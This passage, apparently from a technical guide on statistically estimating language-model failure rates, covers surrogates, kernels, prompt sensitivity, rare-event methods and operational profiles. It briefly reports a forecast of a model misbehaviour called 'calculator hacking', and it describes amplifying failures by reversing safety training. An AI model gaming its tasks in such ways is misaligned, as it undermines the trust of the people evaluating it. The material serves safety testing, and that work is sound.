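The experiments fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues found that with 7 to 20 tests, each of their two LURE methods beat random sampling on only three of nine benchmarks, while ProEval with score features beat it on all nine. In the PPAT experiments, an estimator that averages a surrogate's predictions was sometimes the most accurate at very small budgets, but PPAT overtook it as the number of labels grew. *Scaling Up Active Testing* also found that this estimator usually did worse than LURE on language models, but the surrogate in that paper was fixed, so test results could not change the estimator's output.

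A tester rarely knows the size of the bias in advance. Twenty random tests cannot reveal a bias of 4 points, because their standard error is about 7 points. With so few tests, she has to judge from other evidence whether the new model fails on the same inputs as the earlier ones. If she can run 2,000 random tests, she can measure the surrogate's average error to within about a point and correct for it.

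## Where language model behaviour departs from a smooth surface

A Gaussian process on prompt features can predict scores on untested prompts only if prompts with similar features tend to get similar scores. Language models often break this assumption. A small change of wording can turn a pass into a failure, and two questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty.

### What smoothness is worth

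Novak reviews how fast the worst-case error can fall for functions of d variables whose first s derivatives are bounded. Bakhvalov found the rates in 1959. The last column gives each factor for two derivatives, 16 variables and 256 tests.

| Method | Error falls in proportion to | Factor after 256 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic method | n^(−s/d) | 0.50 |
| Random sampling | n^(−1/2) | 0.06 |
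| Best randomised method | n^(−s/d − 1/2) | 0.03 |

The factors leave out constants, so they show how much the tests reduce each method's error, not how large the error is. In this example, halving the error takes 256 times as many tests with the best deterministic method and four times as many with random sampling. The deterministic method has the better rate only if s is more than half of d, which here means more than eight derivatives. Sixteen variables is realistic, because Huang and colleagues compressed their prompt embeddings to 16 numbers in one experiment. Even testing every combination of one high and one low value per variable would take 65,536 tests.

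The best randomised method uses half the tests to approximate the function and the other half, drawn at random, to correct the approximation's average. This is the difference estimator again. With so many variables, exploiting smoothness improves only a little on random sampling and cannot replace it.

These are worst-case rates, and a real score function may depend on only a few features. Mahsereci and Karvonen prove that if the score function belongs to the family that the kernel generates, the error of Bayesian quadrature falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), whether the inputs are chosen at random or by integral variance reduction. For a Matérn kernel, every function in that family is continuous and has, roughly speaking, more than d/2 derivatives, so the family excludes a score that jumps from 0 to 1. Apart from some special cases, Mahsereci and Karvonen don't consider Bayesian quadrature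 a serious competitor to random sampling in high dimensions.

### What a kernel implies about two similar prompts

The squared exponential kernel gives two prompts at distance r a correlation of exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Matérn kernels have an extra parameter, ν, that controls smoothness. The summariser example used the roughest kernel in the table below, Matérn ½, with a length-scale of 20 pages.

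Suppose two prompts are a tenth of a length-scale apart and each score has a prior standard deviation of 0.4.

| Kernel | Derivatives of a typical function | Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn ½ | 0 | 0.905 | 0.17 |
| Matérn 3/2 | 1 | 0.987 | 0.07 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 2 | 0.992 | 0.05 |
| Squared exponential | Unlimited | 0.995 | 0.04 |

If one prompt passes and the other fails, their scores differ by 1. That is about 6 standard deviations under Matérn ½ and 25 under the squared exponential kernel, so such a pair is practically impossible under either kernel. A noise term makes the pair less improbable, but the surrogate then learns less from every test.

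### Rewording and reformatting

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one language model to reword problems from three benchmarks and another to discard any rewording that changed the correct answer. Eight open-weight models then answered the original and reworded problems at temperature 0, which removes random variation between runs.

Adding whitespace, the least harmful of 32 kinds of change, turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. At least one rewording changed the result for 67.2% of problems. A single rewording changed the result for 30% of those, or about a fifth of all problems. At the models' average accuracy of 59%, that rate of change implies a correlation of only about 0.6 between the scores on a problem and on its rewording.

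No person checked the rewordings or the grading. When other models did the rewording and grading, the share of problems where at least one rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one fell from 46% to about 35%. Some of these changes also look like grading or output errors. For example, Qwen3-8B supposedly failed three of five versions of a problem that only requires adding 4 × $3 and 2 × $5.

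Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier studies came from rigid grading. They tried 12 instruction templates on seven models. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5 when a language model judged the answers instead of a rigid scoring rule.

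Individual results were less stable than these averages. People checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and only 73% got the same result every time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. A surrogate has to predict individual results, so this instability affects it even when the average barely moves.

### Similar prompts of different difficulty

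Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, which may have little to do with how hard it is. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) compared closeness in embedding space with difficulty, measured as the share of 66 models that solved each prompt. With one embedding model, the correlations were 0.20 on GPQA, 0.21 on IFEval, 0.10 on MMLU-Pro and 0.06 on Omni-MATH. The benchmarks' own difficulty ratings gave higher correlations on Omni-MATH, from 0.31 to 0.51 depending on the embedding model, but only 0.13 to 0.25 on GPQA.

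Compressing the embeddings could make this worse. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a simple linear model could predict a question's difficulty from a language model's full internal representation, but that difficulty was not clearly visible in a low-dimensional version. If the same is true of embeddings, a tester who keeps few dimensions to avoid the slow rates above may discard the information she needs.

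### Sharp edges around refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, even when the two share most of their words. For example, the model should answer "How do I kill a Python process?" but refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" If it handles both correctly, the failure score is 0 for both and there is no jump between them. Failures occur in the gap between the model's boundary for refusing and the correct one. This gap can be narrow, with a jump in the score on each side. An estimate that uses a kernel with a length-scale wider than the gap will either miss the failures or spread them to the prompts around it.

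*Safety-Flag* (2026) provides indirect evidence of abrupt changes. It tested models as content moderators, which decide whether to flag a text, and did not measure refusals. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts. On the same prompts, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered the figure to 33%. Rewording the instructions instead lowered it to 49%. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate varied much less, from 21% originally to 16% with the swap and 24% with the rewording. On another benchmark, the swap reduced Gemma 2 9B's false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised its misses from 6% to 46%.

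These changes shifted the average as well as individual results. Testers should not use a surrogate fitted to one format to predict results in another.

### Random answers and repeated runs

When a model's answers vary between runs, each prompt has its own failure probability q. A single run gives 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with average q and variance q(1 − q). The variance is 0.25 for a prompt that fails half the time and 0.0099 for one that fails 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues assume the same noise variance for every prompt, which makes a surrogate give too much weight to results from unpredictable prompts and too little to results from predictable ones.

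Randomness in a model's answers can also make the surface smoother. Near a boundary, q may rise gradually from 0 to 1, whereas it jumps from 0 to 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

Noisy results raise the question of when to repeat a prompt. Suppose the tester draws n prompts at random and runs each one r times. Let B be the variance of q between prompts and W the average of q(1 − q). The variance of her estimate is

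(B + W/r) / n

If runs are the only cost, she should always choose new prompts, because for a fixed total n × r this is smallest at r = 1. Repeats are worthwhile when each new prompt has a cost of its own, such as an expert's fee for a reference answer. If a new prompt costs a and each run costs b, the best number of runs per prompt is

r = √( (a/b) × (W/B) )

Suppose 20% of prompts fail half the time and the others never fail. Then the overall failure rate S is 10%, the variance between prompts B is 0.04, and the average variance between runs of the same prompt W is 0.05. If a new prompt costs $20 and each run costs $1, the best number of runs per prompt, r, is 5. A budget of $1,000 pays for 40 prompts with five runs each, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Running 47 prompts once each costs about the same and gives 4.4 points. A tester can estimate W by running some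 prompts twice and halving the share whose two results differ.

With a surrogate, the decision also depends on the prompt. Let v be the variance of the surrogate's prediction for a prompt before its first run, and let τ = q(1 − q) be the prompt's noise variance. The formula for integral variance reduction implies that the gain from a second run is τ/(2v + τ) times the gain from the first. The table uses v = 0.04.

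| Failure probability q | Gain from a second run, as a share of the first | Relative covariance at which a new prompt is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 87% |
| 10% | 53% | 73% |
| 1% | 11% | 33% |

The last column compares the new prompt's current covariance with S to the covariance the first prompt had before its run, assuming both prompts have the same v and τ. A new prompt above that level is a better choice than a repeat. Repeats therefore make most sense for unpredictable prompts that resemble much of the pool. The tester doesn't know q and must use the surrogate's prediction of it, so earlier results now affect her choice of tests.

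Once the tester has run every prompt in the pool, any further runs must be repeats. Neyman allocation then gives each prompt a number of runs proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the prompt's failure probability. A prompt that fails half the time therefore gets about five times as many runs as one that fails 1% of the time.

### Models designed for pass/fail results

For their pass/fail model, Huang and colleagues used a Gaussian process classifier, which passes a hidden function through an S-shaped curve so that every prediction is a probability between 0 and 1. Its errors were 16.5 percentage points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, compared with 1.1 and 0.5 for their ordinary surrogate with score features. They had to approximate both the fit to earlier models' results and the predictions, and they suggest that the approximation errors may outweigh the benefit of modelling the data correctly.

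Rounding each of the ordinary surrogate's predictions to 0 or 1 before averaging raised the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1.5 to 2.9 points with score features. Rounding discards information that affects the average. If every prompt in a pool has a predicted score of 0.3, the estimate should be 30%, but rounding makes it 0%. This appears to have happened on SVAMP with prompt features, where the rounded estimate was off by 4.1 points, which equals the true failure rate.

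### What a wrong kernel does to the estimate and its uncertainty

A wrong kernel can make the stated uncertainty far too small even when it barely affects the estimate. Suppose a pool contains 50 questions in 20 wordings each, and 10% of the 1,000 prompts fail. The tester runs one wording of each question and assumes that scores on different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.99, when the true value is 0.5.

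Her estimate is almost the plain average of the 50 results, and its typical error is 2.9 percentage points. The surrogate's standard deviation is only 0.4 points, so a nominal 95% interval based on it would contain the true rate only about 22% of the time. The ordinary standard error for 50 random tests, 4.2 points, would somewhat overstate that error.

Mahsereci and Karvonen give a bound that explains how this can happen. For noiseless results, the error is at most the stated standard deviation multiplied by the *norm* of the score function (measured from the prior mean), which grows as the function becomes rougher relative to the kernel. For the two close prompts in the kernel table, with a squared exponential kernel and a prior mean of 0.5, the norm can be as low as 1.25 if both pass or both fail. If one passes and the other fails, the norm is at least 25, so the bound allows an error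 of 25 stated standard deviations.

They also measured the effect of using a wrong kernel for functions of one variable. They tried every combination of five kernels and five ways of choosing inputs on 50 smooth functions and 50 rough ones. To score calibration, they divided each error by the stated standard deviation and averaged the results, so a high score means overconfidence.

When the kernel was rougher than the function, the errors were larger than necessary, but with more than about ten tests the stated uncertainty was about right or too large. When the kernel was slightly too smooth, the errors were mostly as small as with the right kernel, but the stated uncertainty became somewhat too small. For rough functions, the squared exponential kernel did badly on both error and stated uncertainty. All the functions were continuous, which made them easier to handle than a pass/fail score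 with jumps.

Theory supports the same conclusion. With evenly spread inputs and noiseless results, a Matérn kernel that is too smooth can still reach the best possible convergence rate for the function's true smoothness, provided the function has more than about d/2 derivatives. The squared exponential kernel has no comparable guarantee, and its family of functions does not include even a straight line. Random inputs make an overly smooth kernel more harmful because they leave clusters and gaps. A tester who draws tests at random, so that she can correct the surrogate without bias, is therefore safer with a rough kernel such as Matérn ½.

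### Why the average can still be accurate

The failure rate is an average, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rescored a small model on the science questions in ARC-Easy, allowing for different wordings of each answer. In Spanish, 126 results changed from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points. In English, the counts were 102 and 149, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

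Prediction errors cancel in the average only if they are nearly unrelated. If the predictions for 1,000 prompts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, their average is typically off by 1.3 percentage points, but if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.05, it is typically off by 9 points. Paraphrasing can cause correlated errors. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing changed results in both directions but lowered the accuracy of two models with 7 billion parameters by 6 to 10 points.

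The surface can also be rough in the same places for different models. Thakur and colleagues ranked the 32 kinds of rewording by how many correct answers each one made wrong, and the rankings for two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Score features can use these shared patterns without assuming that similar texts get similar scores. This probably helps explain why they worked so much better than prompt features in ProEval, but they require earlier results on the same wording.

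A tester can also replace the Gaussian process with a model that allows jumps. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Integration with Tree-Based Models* (2020) uses a sum of many decision trees. Each tree sorts inputs into groups with yes/no questions, such as whether a document contains a table, and predicts one score per group, so predictions can change abruptly between groups. The method also suits functions that depend on only a few of many features, and some tree models can use categories directly. The method was less accurate than Gaussian processes for some smooth functions with few variables. Trees still need a feature that separates passes from failures, and two wordings with almost the same embedding give a tree little basis for separating them.

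### Checks a tester can run

If she has earlier models' results, the tester can check the embedding before running the new model. For two prompts that a share p₁ and a share p₂ of the earlier models failed, unrelated results would agree with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The excess agreement is the observed share of models with the same result on both prompts, minus the share expected if failures on the two prompts were independent. If a fifth of the models fail each prompt, the expected agreement is 68%, so an observed agreement of 80% is an excess of 12 percentage points. If prompts close together in the embedding show no more excess agreement than random pairs, the embedding is not capturing shared failures.

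A tester can check the kernel by rewording a random sample of prompts and running both versions. If a share s of prompts fail and a share t get a different result when reworded, the correlation between the two versions is about 1 − t/(2s(1 − s)). With s at 10% and t at 9%, the correlation is 0.5. If the kernel gives the same pairs a correlation of 0.99, the tester should use a rougher kernel or a larger noise term.

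To check the intervals, she can treat each earlier model in turn as new, estimate its failure rate from a few tests and see whether the interval contains the known rate. The prior must leave out that model. If the 95% intervals are correct and misses are independent, three or more misses among 15 models would happen less than 4% of the time. She can also calculate the calibration score, which should be about 0.8 if the errors are normally distributed with the stated standard deviation. A score of 3 would mean the intervals are nearly four times too narrow.

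Good intervals for earlier models don't guarantee good intervals for a new one, so the evaluator should also hold back some random tests of the new model. Suppose the surrogate predicts 6 failures in 100 held-out prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the model fails 14. The difference is 3.2 standard deviations, which is strong evidence that the surrogate is wrong. A sample of this size is usually too small to detect a bias much below 5 percentage points. Either way, the evaluator can use the same 100 results in the difference estimator to correct the surrogate's average.

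## Rare failures

A hundred held-out tests can show that a surrogate is wrong by 5 percentage points, but some failures matter at rates hundreds of times lower. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages to the support assistant asks it to send a refund to a new bank account, and the assistant always does so without checking who is asking. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, so a rule that picks tests to reduce the variance of the average is unlikely to pick these messages.

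### A group with 1 in 10,000 of the inputs

Suppose a group of inputs has total probability g, and its average failure score is unrelated to scores elsewhere. If the surrogate gives that average score a variance of v, the group adds this much to the variance of S:

g² × v

If g is 0.0001 and v is 0.16, the group adds 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.004 percentage points. A group with 1% of the traffic and the same v adds 10,000 times as much variance.

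Testing the rare group can remove at most the variance that the group adds to S, so integral variance reduction doesn't choose such a test until every other test would remove less. Suppose the other 99.99% of inputs share an unknown average score, and their individual scores vary independently around it with variance 0.01. After n tests of those inputs, one more removes about 0.01/n² from the variance of S. This stays above 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, the variance the rare group adds, until n reaches 2,500, so a tester with 200 tests never tests the rare group.

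The rule is right if the goal is a small absolute error, because a tester who ignores the group and assumes it always passes will underestimate S by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if all the failures are in the group, she will report a failure rate of zero.

At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means about 100 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability, as a first approximation for independent queries. If failures come in clusters, the average is still 100 a day, but some days have many more failures than others.

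The tester can change which inputs the rule selects first by scoring each failure by its cost. Suppose a misdirected refund costs $5,000 and an ordinary mistake costs $1. The rare group of refund requests then contributes 5,000² times more to the variance, or 0.04, while a group with 1% of the traffic and $1 failures contributes 0.000016. The rule now selects the refund requests first. The tester can use this method only if she already knows that the group exists.

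### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error is the difference between the estimate and the true failure rate, and the relative error is that difference divided by the true rate. If the true rate is 0.01%, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of 0.01 percentage points and a relative error of 100%. With n random tests and a true rate of S, the relative standard error is √((1 − S)/(S × n)), which grows as failures become rarer.

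| True failure rate | Random tests for a standard error of 0.1 percentage points | Random tests for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10,000,000 |

A small absolute error is enough when each failure does little harm, for instance when an employer compares the overall quality of two assistants or estimates how many customers will need a human agent. Relative error matters when the decision depends on the number of serious failures. Examples are deciding how many fraud investigators to hire, checking whether a fix made a failure rarer, and checking whether the rate is below a limit such as 1 in 100,000.

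Underestimating the rate of a dangerous failure is usually worse than overestimating it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn that standard measures of error may not reflect this difference. They also found that estimators for very rare events can collapse to zero.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) judged OpenAI's forecasts by relative error, dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a misbehaviour called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The absolute error was only 0.03 percentage points, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

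### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can come from rare inputs or from rare outputs. In the refund example, the input is rare, and once the tester finds the right kind of message, one run is enough to reveal the failure. An assistant that answers any given message badly one time in 10,000 has the same failure rate. The tester could use any message on it, but would need 10,000 runs on average to see a failure.

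In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

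When failures are rare, good answers wrongly flagged as bad can outnumber the real failures, even if the judge seldom makes mistakes. If 1 answer in 10,000 is bad and the judge wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, about 10 of every 11 flagged answers are good.

### Why estimating requires finding failures

If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 tests has only a 1% chance of containing a failure. Most methods for small probabilities therefore change the inputs or the model to make failures common, then correct for the change, often by importance weighting. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. In relative terms, the standard error is

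√( (1 − r + D) / (r × n) )

where r is the hit rate after the change, and D measures how unevenly the change has raised the probabilities of different failures. D is zero if every failure has become more likely by the same factor.

With r at 50% and D at zero, 100 tests give a relative standard error of 10%, whether the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. To match that precision at a rate of 1 in a billion, random sampling would need 100 billion tests. A high hit rate therefore helps estimate the rate of a rare failure, provided that the search makes all kinds of failure more likely by roughly the same factor.

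Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model that fails more often. They tested this on two small models, including GPT-2, using events as rare as 1 in a billion whose probabilities they could check. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, they used 128 samples from the altered GPT-2 for each estimate. On average, 95% of the estimates for an event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

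### Learning which inputs fail

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* looks for rare inputs by turning school maths problems into templates whose names and numbers are parameters. Each template has about 100,000 versions. A test counts as a failure if the majority of K answers to the same problem is wrong. The failures were highly concentrated. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

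The method learns such patterns with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Start with every value of every parameter equally likely, and run a batch of tests.
2. Keep the failures, and weight each one to correct for how likely the method was to choose it.
3. For each parameter, calculate the weighted share of failures that have each value.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat for ten rounds in total.

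Suppose a parameter has 20 possible values, and one of them accounts for 80% of the failures. The probability of sampling that value starts at 5% and reaches about 54% after ten rounds.

The final step mixes the learned distribution Q with the original distribution P:

sampling distribution = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × P

As in active testing, mixing limits how large the weights can become. With λ at 0.1, the maximum is 10.

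For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling to reach the same precision. The largest saving for any other combination of model and template was 17-fold. The 156-fold saving was for majority votes of 16 answers. With votes of four answers on the same template, the method saved almost nothing. It also saved almost nothing on a template where the model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out.

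If a batch of tests contains no failures, the sampling probabilities stay the same, so the method can't start learning until it finds a failure. For some combinations, a million tests produced no failures, so the paper could only report that the failure rate was below 0.00053%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare result in stages, using artificial prompts generated from another language model's vocabulary rather than from templates. For example, if 10% of answers exceed 500 tokens, 10% of those exceed 1,000, and 20% of those exceed 2,000, the probability of exceeding 2,000 tokens is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts whose answers passed the previous threshold. It needs only the model's answers and a graded score, and can use as few as 200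 tests. But the results apply to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these results as failure rates in real use.

### Raising the failure rate and extrapolating back

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the rate of rare outputs by comparing versions of a model from before and after safety training. In the main example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison such as "==".

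The amplification step reverses the effect of safety training and then pushes further in the same direction. For each possible next token, it calculates

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

An α of −1 gives the safety-trained model, an α of 0 gives the earlier version, and positive values make the suppressed failure more common. Suppose a single token decides whether the code is insecure, with odds of 1 to 10,000 after safety training and 1 to 1,000 before it. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds by ten. At α = 2, the odds are 1 to 10, and failures are easy to count.

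The next step is to choose α. The logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line at first, then levels off as failures become very common. To find the end of the straight part, ALE generates answers at many values of α, which don't need to be labeled, and measures how far the token probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model.

Finally, the tester labels 1,024 answers at the chosen value α* and estimates the rate at any lower value β:

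estimated rate at β = (share that fail at α*) × exp( (β − α*) × slope )

The slope is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing answers change with α. It can be computed from the token probabilities, so one batch is enough. In the main example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 answers (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.6, the estimate for the safety-trained model would be 0.12 × exp(−8.8), or about 1.8 in 100,000. Small errors in the slope change the estimate a lot, since a slope of 1.5 would give 3.2 in 100,000.

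Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly, which went as low as a few in 100,000. At most of the rates they tried to measure, 1,024 direct tests would have produced no failures. Each batch also needed roughly 2,000 unlabelled answers. Pernice and Aranguri developed an earlier version of the idea in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. It fits a line to labelled results at several values of α. With the same number of labels, its typical error was a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

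All the evidence for ALE comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. Some of the failures were harmless. In one task, every failure counted in two of the directly measured rates was a program that loaded the file safely but did not catch an error correctly.

### Following promising partial answers

*Weighted ensemble sampling* leaves the model unchanged and uses more of the test budget on partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from molecular simulation.

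Suppose the tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after a few tokens. She judges that 96 look ordinary and 4 look likely to become harmful. She then copies and drops answers at random within each group until both have 50. The ordinary answers still share a total weight of 0.96 and the suspicious ones 0.04, so each suspicious answer now has a weight of 0.0008. The model continues all 100 answers, and she regroups them at any later pauses. If there are no later pauses, and 5 suspicious answers and no ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%.

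The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but bad groups make it noisier. In one experiment, a small model wrote stories, and about 1.24 in 100,000 were toxic. The table shows the results with 14,336 samples per estimate. The value for direct sampling comes from the standard error formula.

| Method | Standard deviation of estimates, per 100,000 | Samples that were toxic |
|---|---|---|
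| Direct sampling | 2.9 | 0.001% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 4.8 | 97% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by internal states, then toxicity score | 2.0 | 77% |
| Importance weighting with steered activations | 3.7 | 45% |

Grouping by internal states made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient, even though it produced the most toxic stories, because a story's early score is a poor predictor of how the story will end. Even the best version's standard deviation was larger than the true rate, so a single estimate was still unreliable. That version was also one of many that Liu and colleagues tried.

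The method has an advantage if the definition of failure changes after sampling. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the stories, which made failures more than six times as common. Weighted ensemble estimates that used internal states and the old samples were within about 2% of the new rate. Importance-weighted estimates were about 60% off, because those methods had concentrated on the original, narrower set of failures.

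### What each method needs

| Method | Failures it estimates | What the tester needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Rare inputs | Inputs with adjustable parameters | A few parameter values cause most failures |
| Staged thresholds | Rare inputs | Answers and a graded score | Small changes to severe prompts lead to more severe ones |
| ALE | Rare outputs | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | The log failure rate changes in a nearly straight line |
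| Weighted ensemble | Rare outputs | Partial answers, and preferably internal states | Partial answers contain signs of later failure |

ALE assumes a straight line, so its estimate is biased if the line bends. The weighted ensemble relies on partial answers containing signs of failure. If they contain none, its estimate is still unbiased but may be worse than direct sampling's.

A model's developer can see its internal states and full token probabilities, but a company that buys access usually can't. Even the developer needs more than an accurate estimate for one prompt, because S is an average over all prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a few unusual prompts account for most of the risk, the tester has to find them before she can measure their rare outputs.

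### When a failure region is never found

Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, A and B, that are equally common in use. A tester alters the model so that half its answers fail, but only 1 in 10,000 of those failures is of kind B. If she samples 100 answers, she has a 99.5% chance of seeing no B failures. Her estimate is then about half the true rate, with an apparent relative standard error of only 10%. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, one B failure gets such a large weight that the estimate is about 100 times too high. The method is still unbiased, but as Yang and colleagues warn, she cannot tell from the weights she observes whether she has missed a kind of failure.

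This happened in the ALE experiments when Reichherzer and colleagues applied importance weighting to the amplified answers for one coding task. The estimate was 77 times too low because none of the programs that failed in normal use appeared among the amplified failures. The extrapolated estimate for that task was only 31% too high, because it relies on the slope and doesn't need every failure to appear in the sample. But on another task, where most of the usual failures were missing, the extrapolated estimate was about eight times too low. In a separate test, amplifying the model too strongly made one importance-weighted estimate 283 times too low, because the new batch was missing one answer that had supplied 99% of the estimate at a lower setting.

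Mixing in the original distribution may do little to help with rare failures. Suppose the learned distribution never samples a failure region that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original distribution, and a tenth of the tests come from the original distribution. A set of 10,000 tests then has about a 10% chance of hitting the region. The estimate therefore usually omits the region, but a single hit would add 0.1 percentage points, ten times the region's true contribution.

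Forecasts that extrapolate from the worst scores in a test set have the same weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that they tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test set. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues for methods that estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it, but treats this as an unsolved research problem.

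If the tester can name a rare group of risky inputs, she can test it directly. Suppose she runs 100 risky refund requests and 30 fail. If such requests make up 0.01% of traffic, she estimates that they cause about 30 failures per million uses, with a relative standard error of 15%. She can estimate their share of traffic from message logs without running the assistant.

For groups she hasn't thought of, the rule of three at least gives an upper limit on the overall failure rate. After 10,000 random tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 random tests without a failure.

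## Differences between the test and real use

The rule-of-three limit of 0.03% after 10,000 passes holds in real use only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as customers' messages and the scores match how the system would behave with customers. Bayesian quadrature makes the same two assumptions. If either is wrong, choosing better tests from the pool gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate in testing, not in real use.

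### When the mix of inputs is wrong

Let u(x) be the probability of input x in real use, and p(x) its probability under the test distribution. The error from using the wrong distribution is

S_use − S = Σ f(x) [u(x) − p(x)]

For scores between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if f is 1 wherever u is greater than p, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total of the positive differences. Both distributions add up to 1, so the negative differences have the same total size, and each total is half the sum of the absolute differences. The same argument works in the other direction, so

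|S_use − S| ≤ ½ Σ |u(x) − p(x)|

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between test and use.

Suppose billing disputes make up 2% of the pool but 10% of real use. The assistant fails on 30% of them and on 1% of everything else. The failure rates are

- in the test: 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.6%
- in use: 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 3.9%

If the mix within each group is the same in the test pool and in real use, the total variation distance is 8 percentage points, but the actual error is 2.3 points. The error would reach 8 points only if the assistant failed on every billing dispute and nothing else. More tests from the pool would not reduce the error. With 10,000 random tests, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3% to 1.8%, well below the rate in use.

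If the tester knows that billing disputes make up 10% of use, she can weight the two groups' results by their shares of use. She can use the same weights in integral variance reduction, so that c(x) becomes a weighted average over the pool. However, 200 random tests from the pool include only about four billing disputes, which gives the weighted estimate a standard error of 2.4 points. Neyman allocation based on the shares in use would test 68 billing disputes and lower the standard error to 1.0 point.

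Weighting fails if the pool contains no billing disputes, or only ones that are easier than those customers send. The bound still applies when there are none, so if the pool lacks a task that makes up 3% of use but is otherwise representative, the error is at most 3 percentage points.

### Operational profiles

Software reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in use an *operational profile*. They define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a given period in a given environment, so the same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models, measuring the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure, which is (1 − S)ⁿ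 for independent tasks. In the billing example, the probability of 50 successes in a row is 45% with the test mix but 14% with the mix in use.

Their method, HIP-LLM, divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains. Let θᵢⱼ be the success rate in subdomain j of domain i. The subdomains of a domain share a prior, so results in one also inform the estimates for the others. HIP-LLM then combines the success rates using weights from the operational profile:

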